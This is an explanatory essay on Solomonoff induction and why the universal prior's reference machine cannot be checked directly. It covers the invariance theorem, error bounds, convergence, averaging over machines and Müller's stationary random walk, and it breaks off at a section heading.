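# Evaluating a universal prior when its reference machine cannot be checked directly

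## The universal prior and why its machine cannot be checked

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It considers every pattern that a computer program could produce, gives each a starting weight that is smaller for longer programs, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. The method goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The probabilities it assigns before any observations are called the universal prior.

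However, program length is defined only relative to the machine that runs the programs. A pattern with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another, and infinitely many machines could serve as the reference. No experiment can show which one is right, so a universal prior can only be evaluated indirectly. The available methods depend on how the prior works in detail.

### Prediction and priors

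The predictor receives data as a string of bits. It assigns a probability to the next bit, observes the bit, and repeats. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that other induction problems can be put in this form. Forecasting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven already means predicting what comes next, and classifying examples can be re-encoded as the same kind of problem.

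A Bayesian predictor works with a list of hypotheses. Each assigns a probability to every possible string and has a prior weight, the credence it gets before any data. When data arrive, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the weights so they add up to one again.

Suppose two hypotheses, "always zero" and "fair coin", start with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the first five bits are all zero. Five zeros have probability 1 under "always zero", so its weight stays at 0.1. They have probability 1/32 under "fair coin", so its weight falls to about 0.028. After rescaling, "always zero" has about 78% of the weight, and the probability that the next bit is zero is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5, or about 89%.

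Bayes' rule does not determine the prior probability of 1/10. On what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes as the establishment view among Bayesians, nothing else determines it either. On this view, rationality requires people to hold coherent beliefs and update them properly, but a prior only expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, so no prior is universal. Solomonoff's proposal looks like an exception because it includes every computable hypothesis.

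### Machines that imitate other machines

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to read from and write on. This simple design is enough for any calculation that an ordinary computer can do. The widely accepted Church–Turing thesis makes the broader claim that Turing machines can do whatever any mechanical procedure can.

The monotone machine is the convenient type for prediction. It reads its program bit by bit from an input tape, does its intermediate work on a second tape, and writes its output on a third, where it can't erase anything. More program can extend the output but can't change what is already written. This suits a record of observations, because new observations are added without changing earlier ones.

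A universal machine is one that can imitate all the others. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes the usual construction, which lists all the monotone machines as T₁, T₂, T₃, … and gives each machine Tᵢ a codeword I(i). When the universal machine U receives I(i) followed by a program p, it does whatever Tᵢ would do with p alone. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so that U can separate the codeword from the program.

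Nothing here fixes the order of the list or which machines get the short codewords. Each admissible way of assigning codewords gives a different universal machine. The reference machine is the one chosen to measure program length.

### The prior itself

Now feed U random bits, flipping a fair coin for each bit of input that it reads. The universal prior probability of a string x is the probability that U's output begins with x. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so:

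M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

The word "minimal" prevents double counting. If the program 011 makes U print x, then 0110 and 0111 do too, but every run of coin flips that starts with either of them also starts with 011, so only 011 goes into the sum.

The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1, given the data x so far, is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

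Suppose, unrealistically, that only three minimal programs make U print 000, one of them 3 bits long and the other two 5 bits long. Then M(000) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 6/32. The 3-bit program next prints a zero, one of the 5-bit programs next prints a one, and the other prints nothing more. So M(0000) = 4/32 and M(0001) = 1/32, and dividing each by M(000) gives a probability of 4/6 for a zero and 1/6 for a one.

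Those add up to 5/6, and the missing 1/6 belongs to the program that stopped producing output. A function that loses probability in this way is called a semimeasure. M(x0) + M(x1) may be less than M(x), whereas a probability measure requires them to be equal.

Some probability is lost after every string, however long. Wood and colleagues proved that for every prior built this way, the share of M(x) lost after a string x of length n is at least a fixed constant times 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting description of n. This is because any program whose output begins with x can be turned into a slightly longer program that prints x and then nothing, by adding an instruction to stop after n bits.

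It is less clear what the missing probability stands for. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang (2025) compares it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg is not convinced, because a string that can encode anything could also encode the end of the universe. He regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity. Solomonoff also described a version that rescales the predictions so that they add up to one (4/5 and 1/5 in the miniature case), but rescaling makes the values even harder to approximate.

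### Where the leak came from

Solomonoff developed these ideas around 1960, largely at the Zator Company, which Gács and Vitányi, in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe as a small research outfit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 1964 paper offered four models of induction, one of which assigns each string a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Solomonoff acknowledged that the paper contained few rigorous results, and he already discussed how much the models depended on the exact machine.

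Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the universal prior rigorous. In their 1970 paper *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, Zvonkin and Levin pointed out that no computable probability measure is universal among the computable ones. Hilary Putnam had already used this kind of diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Levin therefore widened the class to semi-computable measures, which a computer can approximate from below with estimates that only rise towards the true value. This larger class includes the leaky cases, and it has a universal member, R. For any other member Q, there is a constant C such that C · R(x) is at least Q(x) for every string x. This property is called dominance, and it means that R gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that Q gives it.

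Zvonkin and Levin took R to be what people mean by "a priori probability", the probability to use when nothing is known about a sequence. They also worked out that after a run of n zeros, R gives a one a probability of the order of 1/n, for most n. They warned against taking this too literally. Ten thousand years of sunrises do not put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 3,650,000, because people know other things about the sun.

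### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

The formula for M has a second reading. Every program that gets any output from U consists of a codeword I(i) and then a program for Tᵢ, so the sum splits up by machine:

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) · νᵢ(x)

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, when fed its own coin flips, prints something that begins with x. Each νᵢ is a hypothesis about the data. For example, a machine that ignores its input and prints only zeros gives the hypothesis "zeros forever", and one that copies its input to its output gives "fair coin". So the universal prior is an ordinary Bayesian mixture with a weight of 2^(−codeword length) on each hypothesis, and M(x1)/M(x) is what Bayesian updating on that list produces. Dominance also follows, because M(x) can't be smaller than any single term in the sum.

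The converse also holds, and this is the direction that matters for the choice of machine. Wood and colleagues showed that for any positive weights that add up to at most one and that a computer can approximate from below, some universal machine has exactly that mixture as its prior. Their construction breaks each weight into powers of two and assigns a codeword to each power. A weight of 5/16 is 1/4 + 1/16, so the machine behind that hypothesis gets one codeword of 2 bits and another of 4 bits. A standard theorem guarantees that there are enough codewords as long as the weights total no more than one. The two constructions therefore yield the same set of priors, apart from a technicality about the value at the empty string. Earlier work had established only that they agree up to constant factors.

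So choosing a reference machine means choosing prior weights. This is the entire subjective choice that Solomonoff's method seemed to have removed, although it looks like an engineering detail. Sterkenburg reports that people working on the theory widely regard this as one of its main challenges.

He goes further and argues that even the fair coin is optional, since other computable sources of random bits can replace it and, with suitable machines, generate the same set of priors. That makes it harder to say that the universal prior favours patterns that are simple in any deeper sense than having a high probability under that prior. Shortness is relative to a coding scheme, just as probability is relative to a distribution. All the priors in the set give every computable hypothesis a weight above zero, but the size of each weight depends on the machine.

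### Machines A and B

Two hypotheses and two machines are enough to show the trouble. The hypotheses are "zeros forever" and "1,000 zeros, then ones".

| | Zeros forever | 1,000 zeros, then ones | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 5 bits | 12 bits | 128 to 1 for zeros forever |
| Machine B | 12 bits | 5 bits | 128 to 1 for the switch |

The lengths determine the odds. On A, the weights are 2^(−5) and 2^(−12), so the odds are 2^7, or 128 to 1. On B, the odds are 1 to 128.

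The first thousand bits are all zeros. Both hypotheses give each of these bits probability 1, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 1 and the odds stay the same. The two machines yield identical, correct predictions for all thousand bits. For bit 1,001, the prior from A gives another zero a probability of 128/129, or about 99.2%, while the prior from B gives it 1/129, or about 0.8%.

The toy ignores every other hypothesis. A real universal prior would also have weight on "999 zeros, then ones", on "fair coin", on "zeros except at square-numbered places", and so on without end, and the true percentages would come out differently. It isn't misleading about what is possible, though. A weight of 2^(−5) on the switch, 2^(−12) on zeros forever and the remainder spread over everything else is a perfectly legal weighting, so by the theorem of Wood and colleagues a universal machine with those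 weights exists. Nor does it clash with the 1/n result. That result holds only up to a constant factor, the constant depends on the machine, and a large enough constant can absorb one wild prediction at bit 1,001. (The invariance theorem, which bounds how far any two fixed machines can differ, leaves the same room, because the bound can be as large as one likes.)

A and B both satisfy the definition of a universal machine, so any reason to prefer A has to come from outside that definition. Most people will feel that B is rigged, because it has something like a built-in instruction for "a thousand zeros and then ones" and needs a roundabout program to print plain zeros. But a programmer who had only used B would find the switch to ones natural to write, and would have to explain "zeros forever" as the switching pattern with the switch removed.

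### Three ways of being uncheckable

When people say that a universal prior "cannot be checked," they can mean any of at least three things, and a method that helps with one may not help with the others.

One sense in which the machine cannot be checked is that nobody can calculate the prior's values. A computer can estimate M(x), the prior's value for x, by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever another minimal program of length ℓ prints x. The estimate never decreases, but a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later, so nobody knows at any stage how far the estimate is below M(x).

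Predictions are harder to approximate than the values themselves, because a prediction is a ratio of two values and the estimates of both can rise as the search continues. In the miniature case above, a search that has found only the 3-bit program gives another zero a probability of 100%. When it finds the two 5-bit programs, that probability falls to 67%, and it would rise again if a further program for four zeros were found. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are not even semi-computable. The estimates eventually converge, but a later estimate needn't be better than an earlier one.

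Opinions differ on how much this matters. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call it the main drawback of the universal prior. Zvonkin and Levin thought it stood in the way of using R as a foundation for statistics. Solomonoff, who invented the prior, maintained in a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He may be right about practice, but in practice people run computable approximations, which lack the full guarantee. The method for addressing this sense of "cannot be checked" is therefore to build and test such approximations, then ask how much we can infer about the universal prior from the results.

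A different objection is that no observation can show which machine is correct. This would remain a problem even if the prior could be computed. Suppose an oracle gave the values of M for machine A and machine B to any precision. The evaluator could then compare the two priors but would still have no fact that singles out A. Both priors give every finite string a probability above zero, so no finite run of data can refute either.

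It's not obvious what "correct" would mean here. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai (2012) notes that Solomonoff induction is supposed to make Occam's razor precise, but it has a free parameter, the universal machine. Nobody seems able to define complexity without such a parameter, and Dai asks what that means and whether complexity is subjective.

The equivalence between machines and weights implies that complexity in this sense is exactly as subjective as a prior, but it leaves open whether some priors are better than others. A reader who replied to Dai observed that any language lets some theories be stated briefly. English is good for describing minds, Turing machines for discrete systems like cellular automata, and some other conceivable language for continuous mathematics, so Maxwell's equations need a longer program on one machine than on another. The same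 reader noted that the best possible starting point would be "just the actual answer". That is true but doesn't help, because only someone who already knows the true source (the distribution that generates the data) can identify a machine that has a one-bit program for it.

Lang finds the dependence on a machine unnatural too, so he treats the universal prior as a useful model and doubts that the world is really sampled from it. He guesses that the priors evolution built into human brains may do better on short stretches of data.

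Most of the available methods bear on this complaint about the machine. An evaluator can work out how much damage a change of machine could do. Someone with views about which machines are reasonable can rule some out before seeing any data, and the feeling that B is rigged would have to be justified at this stage. An evaluator can also compare machines on real data by scoring each prediction, but would still have to decide what to conclude from a good score, because A and B can tie for a thousand rounds and disagree completely on the next.

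The last meaning concerns the prior's contents. M(x) is a sum over infinitely many hypotheses. The choice of machine determines their weights, but nobody can go through them all to see which ones have the most weight. Dai asks what Solomonoff induction actually implies about, for example, whether people live in a universe that runs on physics and has no creator, or in a simulation, and nobody knows the answer.

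The oracle wouldn't help much with this one either, because different weights can produce the same probabilities. Lang's example has two hypotheses and a third that is an even blend of them. A weight of 1/3 on each of the three gives every string the same probability as a weight of 1/2 on each of the original two and zero on the blend. Someone who knew every value of M would therefore know every prediction but still couldn't determine a unique set of weights.

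An evaluator can still argue about the prior's contents in general terms. Some kinds of hypothesis might have short programs on almost any machine, and some of those might predict well for a long time and then go badly wrong, as the switching hypothesis does at bit 1,001. The evaluator can also set the contents aside and look at the decisions a prior leads to, since two priors with very different contents may lead to the same action. Priors that agree on nearly every bit may also lead to different actions.

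## Working out how much depends on the machine

An evaluator who cannot find out which machine is right can still work out how much a different choice would change the results. For any two given machines, the total difference over many predictions is at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. The guarantee is much weaker for any single prediction.

### The invariance theorem

The calculation uses log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for a probability of 1/8, and 0 for a probability of 1. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so their losses add, and the total loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x).

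Take two universal machines, U and V. Let c, the translation constant, be the length in bits of U's codeword for V. With probability 2^(−c), U's first c coin flips spell out that codeword, and from then on U is as likely as V to print something that begins with x. So for every string x:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives:

total loss of U on x ≤ total loss of V on x + c

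This is the invariance theorem stated for prediction. In its more familiar form, the shortest program for x on U is at most c bits longer than the shortest one on V. The proof assumes nothing about where x comes from. V can also simulate U, with a constant c′, so the two total losses never differ by more than the larger of c and c′.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, show how strong this is by comparing it with a fair coin and a slightly biased one. As a run of heads gets longer, the ratio between its probabilities under the two coins grows without limit. If the biased coin lands heads 51% of the time, the ratio passes 2^100 after about 3,500 heads. For two universal priors with translation constants of 100 bits, the ratio never exceeds 2^100 for any string, however long.

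The argument works even if V is not universal. If U has a codeword of k bits for some hypothesis, then U's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most k bits. Sterkenburg gives the general version for any Bayesian mixture, whose loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. On machine A, where "zeros forever" takes 5 bits, the prior's total loss is therefore never more than 5 bits above the loss from predicting zeros from the start.

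*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that no weighting that a short program can approximate from below improves on the universal weighting's guarantees by more than a constant. Machines A and B also differ by only a constant, so this result does not establish which of them gives better guarantees.

### What 100 bits and 2,000 bits allow

Suppose c is 100 and the data run to 10,000 bits. U then loses at most 100 bits more than V over the whole run, or 0.01 bit per prediction on average. A gap of 0.01 bit corresponds to U giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.894 where V gives it 0.900.

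But this is only an average, and the whole 100 bits may fall on one prediction. For example, in the two-hypothesis toy example with machines A and B, the translation constant is 7 bits in each direction. On a string of 1,000 zeros followed by a one, neither machine has any loss on the zeros. On the last bit, the loss is about 7.01 bits for A and 0.01 for B, so A falls behind by the full 7 bits at once.

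The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for single predictions. Applying it in one direction to x followed by a zero, and in the other direction to x followed by a one, shows that the odds between a zero and a one can differ between U and V by a factor of at most 2^(c + c′), and more data do not reduce this bound. For A and B the factor is 2^14, or 16,384, which is exactly the ratio between odds of 128 to 1 for a zero and 128 to 1 against it. With 100 bits each way, it is 2^200.

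Now suppose c is 2,000 and there are only 1,000 bits of data. Even if V predicts every bit perfectly, the theorem guarantees only that U's total loss is at most 2,000 bits. Answering "50%" every time, which ignores the data, loses exactly 1,000 bits. The guarantee beats constant 50% answers only after 2,000 predictions, and it takes 200,000 to bring the guaranteed average loss down to 0.01 bit per prediction.

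Hutter says that translation constants are of reasonable size for natural universal machines, but his standard for "reasonable" is generous. He counts 100 as reasonable, allows that 2^30 may be, and rules out 2^500. A constant of 2^30 bits is about 134 megabytes, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee for any data set smaller than that.

### Solomonoff's error bound

The same reasoning can compare the prior with the truth. Assume the data come from a computable true source μ. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is a one, given the data so far, and let q be the probability that the universal prior gives. By a standard inequality, the prior's expected loss on that bit is at least (2/ln 2)(p − q)² bits more than that of a predictor that knows p. For instance, if p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the extra loss is 0.0294 bits and the lower bound is 0.0289 bits.

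Dominance limits the sum of these extra losses. Let K(μ), the complexity of the true source, be the length of its shortest codeword on the reference machine. The extra losses then add up to at most K(μ) bits, and so:

expected sum of (p − q)² over all predictions ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Rathmanner and Hutter credit this result to Solomonoff's 1978 paper. Their version adds the error in the probability of a zero to the error in the probability of a one, so their figure is twice as large, and they allow for a further constant. The sum runs over infinitely many predictions but stays finite, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

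The choice of machine affects the limit on total squared error through K(μ). If the true source has a complexity of 100 bits on one machine, the total squared error is at most about 35. Another machine that needs 1,000 bits to imitate the first may need 1,100 bits to describe the same source, which raises the limit to about 381. The last two columns below translate these totals into predictions, assuming all the errors are the same size.

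| Complexity of the true source | Total squared error, at most | Predictions that could be off by 0.5 | Predictions that could be off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 34.7 | 138 | 3,465 |
| 1,100 bits | 381.2 | 1,524 | 38,123 |

Either total is small over ten million predictions, but a limit of 381 is worthless over 1,000. Someone who always answers "50%" is never off by more than 0.5, so their total squared error over 1,000 predictions can't exceed 250.

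The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a source can produce a long, simple, easily predicted sequence and then suddenly become complicated. A bad machine can cause a similarly late error even when the source never changes. On machine B, "zeros forever" takes 12 bits, which allows a total squared error of about 4.2. If the zeros do continue forever, B's prediction at bit 1,001 is off by 0.992, which contributes a squared error of about 1 to that total. The bound permits this error after a thousand perfect predictions just as it would at the start.

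Hutter did prove a limit for individual predictions, but it is weak. For a computable sequence, the probability that the prior gives to a wrong nth bit is at most 2^(2Km − K(n)), up to a constant. Here Km is the length of the shortest program for the sequence so far, and K(n), as before, is the length of the shortest description of n. At bit 1,001 on machine B, Km is 12 and K(n) is roughly 17 by Hutter's estimate. The formula then gives a limit of more than 100, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

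Hutter also proved that the probability of a change after n identical observations has a lower limit proportional to 2^(−K(n)), so it never reaches zero. It is greatest when n has a short description. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, the prior gives a change a higher probability after 1,000,000 identical observations than after 982,093, although both probabilities are very small.

### Fixing the machines first or the data first

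People who find the invariance theorem reassuring and people who find it empty are often thinking of two different statements. For any two universal machines, there is a constant that bounds how much the complexity of any string can differ between them. But no single constant does this for every pair of machines.

The equivalence between machines and weights makes this easy to prove. For any data x, however long, and any continuation y, some universal machine gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis "x, then y, then zeros forever" and spreads the remaining 0.01 over everything else. This hypothesis gives x a probability of 1, so it keeps its full 0.99 when x arrives, while all the others together keep at most 0.01. The prior from this machine therefore gives y a probability of at least 99% after x.

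So for two fixed machines, the average difference in loss per bit goes to zero as the data grow. But once the data are fixed, one can always choose a machine that leads to whatever verdict one likes. Sterkenburg similarly points out that the ratio between the probabilities two universal priors give a particular string can be anything, depending on the machines chosen.

Rathmanner and Hutter say that the choice of machine matters only for "short" sequences. This is right if "short" means short compared with the machines' translation constants. But those constants can be arbitrarily large, so even a terabyte of data is short for some machines.

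In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) uses the word "gruesome" for machines like B, on which the late switch has the shorter program. The name alludes to "grue", a colour word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

An evaluator who commits to a machine before seeing the data can't tailor it to the observations. The machine may still, by chance, favour a hypothesis that matches the data so far and then departs from the truth.

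### Convergence with probability one

Defenders of the universal prior often reply that different machines eventually lead to the same predictions. Neth calls this the convergence reply. It relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which implies here that if the data come from a computable source μ, then with probability one the predictions of any universal prior converge to those of μ. The predictions of any two universal priors therefore also converge to each other. Rathmanner and Hutter note that this convergence holds for any event in the infinite future, not just the next bit.

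"With probability one" means that the set of sequences on which convergence fails has probability zero under μ. If μ is deterministic, it gives all its probability to a single sequence, so convergence must hold on that sequence. Any two universal priors therefore eventually agree about any sequence that a program can generate, such as all zeros or the digits of π.

Universal priors lack the much stronger property of convergence on every sequence. Sterkenburg reports, from his 2018 dissertation, that for each pair of universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge.

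This can seem to contradict the invariance theorem, but a bounded difference in total loss is compatible with permanent disagreement as long as the gains and losses cancel. Imagine that one predictor always gives a one a probability of 0.6, another always gives it 0.4, and the data alternate between one and zero. The first predictor gains 0.585 bits on each one and gives them back on the next zero. Their total losses never differ by more than 0.585 bits, while their predictions differ by 0.2 forever. (Real universal priors would soon detect a plain alternation, so with them this can only happen on a sequence that no program generates.)

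How much these exceptions matter depends on whether nature is computable. They have zero probability under every computable source, so someone who is sure the data come from such a source can ignore them. Sterkenburg thinks this assumption is hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who says that, as far as he knows, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

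Rathmanner and Hutter show that when a computable predictor does well on an incomputable source, the universal prior does nearly as well. Consider a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The rule is computable and short, so by dominance the universal prior's total loss can exceed the rule's by at most the length of the rule's codeword. This bound on total loss doesn't make two universal priors converge on every sequence.

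None of the convergence results specifies when two machines will come to agree, so an evaluator with a finite record can't tell from the theorem whether two particular machines already agree or are still at the equivalent of bit 1,000. The theorem also covers only the universal priors. Neth's dilemma arises because computable approximations to these priors do not always converge.

### Putting existing knowledge in front of the data

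Rathmanner and Hutter accept that short data can lead to arbitrary predictions, so they propose adding existing knowledge to the data. Let y be a record of what people already know and x the new observations. The predictor then predicts the continuation of yx, which is y followed by x, rather than of x alone. If y is the whole of scientific knowledge, they argue, the choice of machine will hardly affect the prediction.

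They also describe a variant in which the machine reads y from an extra input tape, and each hypothesis's complexity is the length of its description given y. This variant suits knowledge in the form of a partial theory, while earlier measurements are more naturally put in front of the data. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory.

Their example of a sequence of identical images shows what the method can achieve. Suppose describing the image takes about a million bits. Before any image arrives, the limit on total error is proportional to that length. After the first image, "the same image again" is a short description of the source, and the limit on future errors drops to a small constant. In general, the limit after n observations depends on the complexity of the true source given those observations, plus K(n).

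The improvement comes from the relevance of y, and length alone does not help in the worst case. Suppose that c and c′ are both 2,000, that y has 10 million bits and that x has 1,000. Over the whole of yx, U can lose at most 2,000 bits more than V, which is negligible when averaged over 10 million predictions. But y is already known, so only the 1,000 predictions of x matter, and the entire difference may fall on them. U could even lose 4,000 bits more than V on x, if it had lost 2,000 bits less than V by the end of y and 2,000 more by the end of yx.

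For machines A and B, 10 million bits about unrelated matters would leave the odds at bit 1,001 unchanged. Records of many similar sequences that stayed at zero past their thousandth bit would probably help a lot, because "like the earlier ones" would then be a short description on either machine. People would also look for such records in practice, so the proposal partly explains why the problem rarely feels urgent to scientists.

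Prior knowledge doesn't remove the dependence on the machine, however. The 99% construction works for yx as it did for x, so for any scientific record and any continuation of it, some universal machine makes that continuation nearly certain. Hutter's own claim is more careful than the version with Rathmanner. He says that prior knowledge makes predictions less sensitive to "reasonable" machines, and he puts the word in quotation marks. Someone therefore has to say which machines are reasonable before the method can work as claimed. The record also has to be turned into bits, and Neth notes that there are many ways to encode a real problem, so the choice of language matters here too.

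### Claiming only what holds for every machine

Another response is to keep the arbitrary machine and give up every claim that depends on it. A recent example appears in McQueen and Müller's paper, a structured debate between a realist, who believes in an external physical world, and an idealist, who believes that first-person states are fundamental and physical worlds emerge from them.

In the simplest model of the idealist's theory, a finite string of bits describes everything about someone at a given moment. A universal prior, rescaled so that its predictions sum to one, gives the chance of each possible next bit. The theory treats these chances as objective, so it would be awkward if they varied with an arbitrary choice of machine. McQueen and Müller therefore accept a claim as part of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, and they require the machine to stay the same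 as the data grow. They point out that algorithmic information theory already works this way, since its theorems hold for all universal machines and its numerical statements hold up to a constant factor.

Several claims discussed so far pass this test. After n ones, the probability of another one tends to 1 as n grows. If a computable source generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. But two other claims fail. One is that "zeros forever" starts out 128 times as probable as the switch to ones, and the other is that bit 1,001 will probably be a zero.

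The policy is consistent, but it supports very few conclusions about any particular case, and it makes the idealist's main application, the Boltzmann brain problem, harder to defend. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that random fluctuations assemble for a moment, complete with false memories. Some models of the universe contain far more of these than ordinary observers, which seems to imply that anyone is probably a Boltzmann brain. The idealist answers that, given a person's present state x, the next hundred or so bits are much more likely to describe ordinary experience continuing than sudden disintegration.

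That claim is about what follows a given x, and for any x the 99% construction gives a universal machine that favours disintegration. The claim can therefore hold for every machine only if it is restricted to x that are long enough, and how long depends on the machine.

McQueen and Müller acknowledge that their predictions are for long strings. They compare this with perturbation theory, an approximation method in physics that works when some quantity, such as the strength of an interaction, is small. Physicists use it successfully without defining "small" exactly. The comparison describes scientific practice fairly, but physicists can measure the strength of an interaction, whereas nobody can measure how far a machine is from the right one. The realist's two objections in the debate concern what the chances apply to and how much a Boltzmann brain's state reveals about its surroundings, so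 they do not test this part of the theory.

The policy becomes more informative if it covers a limited group of machines instead of all of them. Suppose one machine in the group can imitate each of the others, and each of them can imitate it, with at most 7 extra bits. By the rule for single predictions, if that machine gives odds of more than 2^14 to 1 for some outcome, every machine in the group gives that outcome better than even odds. Suppose also that its odds for another zero after n zeros are n to 1, in line with Zvonkin and Levin's estimate. Then after more than 16,384 zeros, every machine in the group gives another zero better than even odds. If the limit is 100 bits each way, this is guaranteed only after more than 2^200 zeros, a number with 61 digits.

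## Narrowing the choice of machine before any data

A limit of 7 or 100 bits between machines helps only if someone can say which machines belong to the group. Several people have proposed criteria that don't use a machine's track record. Perhaps the most natural is size, because a very small machine seems to have no room for anything like a built-in instruction for "a thousand zeros and then ones".

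### Small machines

*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) offers a good candidate. The lambda calculus is a notation for defining functions and applying them to one another, and it can express any computation. Tromp encodes its expressions as strings of bits. The universal machine reads bits until it has a complete expression, then applies that expression to the rest of the input, as Tromp explains in his remarks for the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, is only 232 bits long.

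However, the interpreter's length depends on the language it is written in. Tromp's version in C takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) presents one in machine code for ordinary x86-64 processors, which takes 3,064 bits. The programs differ in their features, so the comparison is rough. The 232-bit interpreter is written in binary lambda calculus itself, so its length shows only that the language is small by its own standard.

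No machine needs extra bits to imitate itself, so ranking machines by how many bits a given machine needs to imitate them would always put that machine first. Starting with an arbitrary machine and repeatedly switching to the one that the current machine describes most briefly would not solve this problem, because a designer can build a machine that gives its own description the shortest code. The process would stop at such a machine whatever else the machine contained.

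*Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several more small machines to choose from, including another binary encoding of the lambda calculus. Such machines are designed to replace the unspecified constants in theorems with actual numbers. For example, the web page *Binary Lambda Calculus* explains that the translation constant from Tromp's language to any other is the length of an interpreter for the other language written in Tromp's. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight commands, takes 893 bits. So the total loss of the prior from Tromp's machine is never more than 893 bits above that of the prior from a Brainfuck machine.

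Small size doesn't guarantee a sensible prior, though. Consider a machine that starts by reading up to a million bits. If they are all zeros, it treats the rest of its input as a program for Tromp's machine. If it reads a one, it immediately starts copying the rest of its input to its output. Its description is short because it only has to count to a million and then call another machine. It is universal because a million zeros followed by the right program will make it simulate any other machine. But it gives "fair coin" nearly all the prior weight and leaves 2^(−1,000,000) for everything else. After 990,000 zeros in a row in the data, the prior would still give another zero a probability of about 50%.

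One could exclude this machine by also requiring an acceptable machine to simulate some familiar one with a short codeword. This is sensible, but it means assuming that the familiar machine is a good one.

### Averaging over all machines

If no single machine stands out, perhaps each hypothesis should get a weighted average of its prior weights on all universal machines. There are infinitely many machines, so they can't all be weighted equally. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

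Averaging over the first n machines on a list and letting n grow does not help either, because the limit depends on the order of the list. Suppose that infinitely many machines give some hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and infinitely many others give it practically none. If the list has two machines of the first kind for every one of the second, the average tends to about 1/3. If the same machines are reordered so that there is one of the first kind for every two of the second, the average tends to about 1/6.

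One can of course just pick some unequal weights. But suppose a computer can list the machines and calculate the weights. The average is then another mixture of all the hypotheses, with weights that a computer can approximate from below. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, some single universal machine has exactly this mixture as its prior. So averaging in this way amounts to choosing one more machine. (A hyperprior, which lets data update the weights on machines, also needs weights to start from.)

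### Müller's random walk

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive the weights from the machines themselves, using the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate.

In his example, N is a natural universal computer and s is a string of a million random bits. The probability that N prints exactly s when fed random input is about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a rigged computer, R. If the input is a single 0, R prints s. If the input begins with a 1, R does whatever N would do with the remaining bits. R is universal too, since it can do everything N can, but it prints s with probability greater than 1/2.

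Computer R needs one extra bit to imitate computer N, but N needs about a million to imitate R because it must be given s.

Müller turned this difference into a random process. It starts with any universal computer and gives it one bit. This defines a new computer, which responds to any further input as the old one would if that bit came first. At least one of the two possible bits must lead to a computer that is still universal. The process flips a fair coin to choose the bit if both do, and otherwise uses the one that does. It then repeats the step from the new computer. From R, the process always moves to N, because R can do nothing useful after a 0. To get back from N to R, it would have to produce about a million particular bits.

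The hope was that this random walk would settle down, so that the long-run probability of being at each computer could serve as its weight. Such a set of probabilities is called a stationary distribution. It has to satisfy

μ(U) = Σ_V μ(V) · P(V → U)

where μ(U) is the weight of computer U and P(V → U) is the probability of moving from V to U in one step. In other words, taking another step leaves the weights unchanged.

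Suppose there are only two computers, one rigged and one natural. The walk moves from the rigged computer to the natural one with probability 1/2, moves back with probability 1/1,000, and otherwise stays put. In the long run, it must move equally often in each direction, so the natural computer must have 500 times the weight of the rigged one, or about 99.8% of the total. The machine-independent probability of a string would then be the weighted average of its probabilities on the two computers.

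This criterion would penalise only machines that take more bits to imitate than they need to imitate others. Machines A and B each need 7 bits to imitate the other, so they would tie.

### Why the walk never settles

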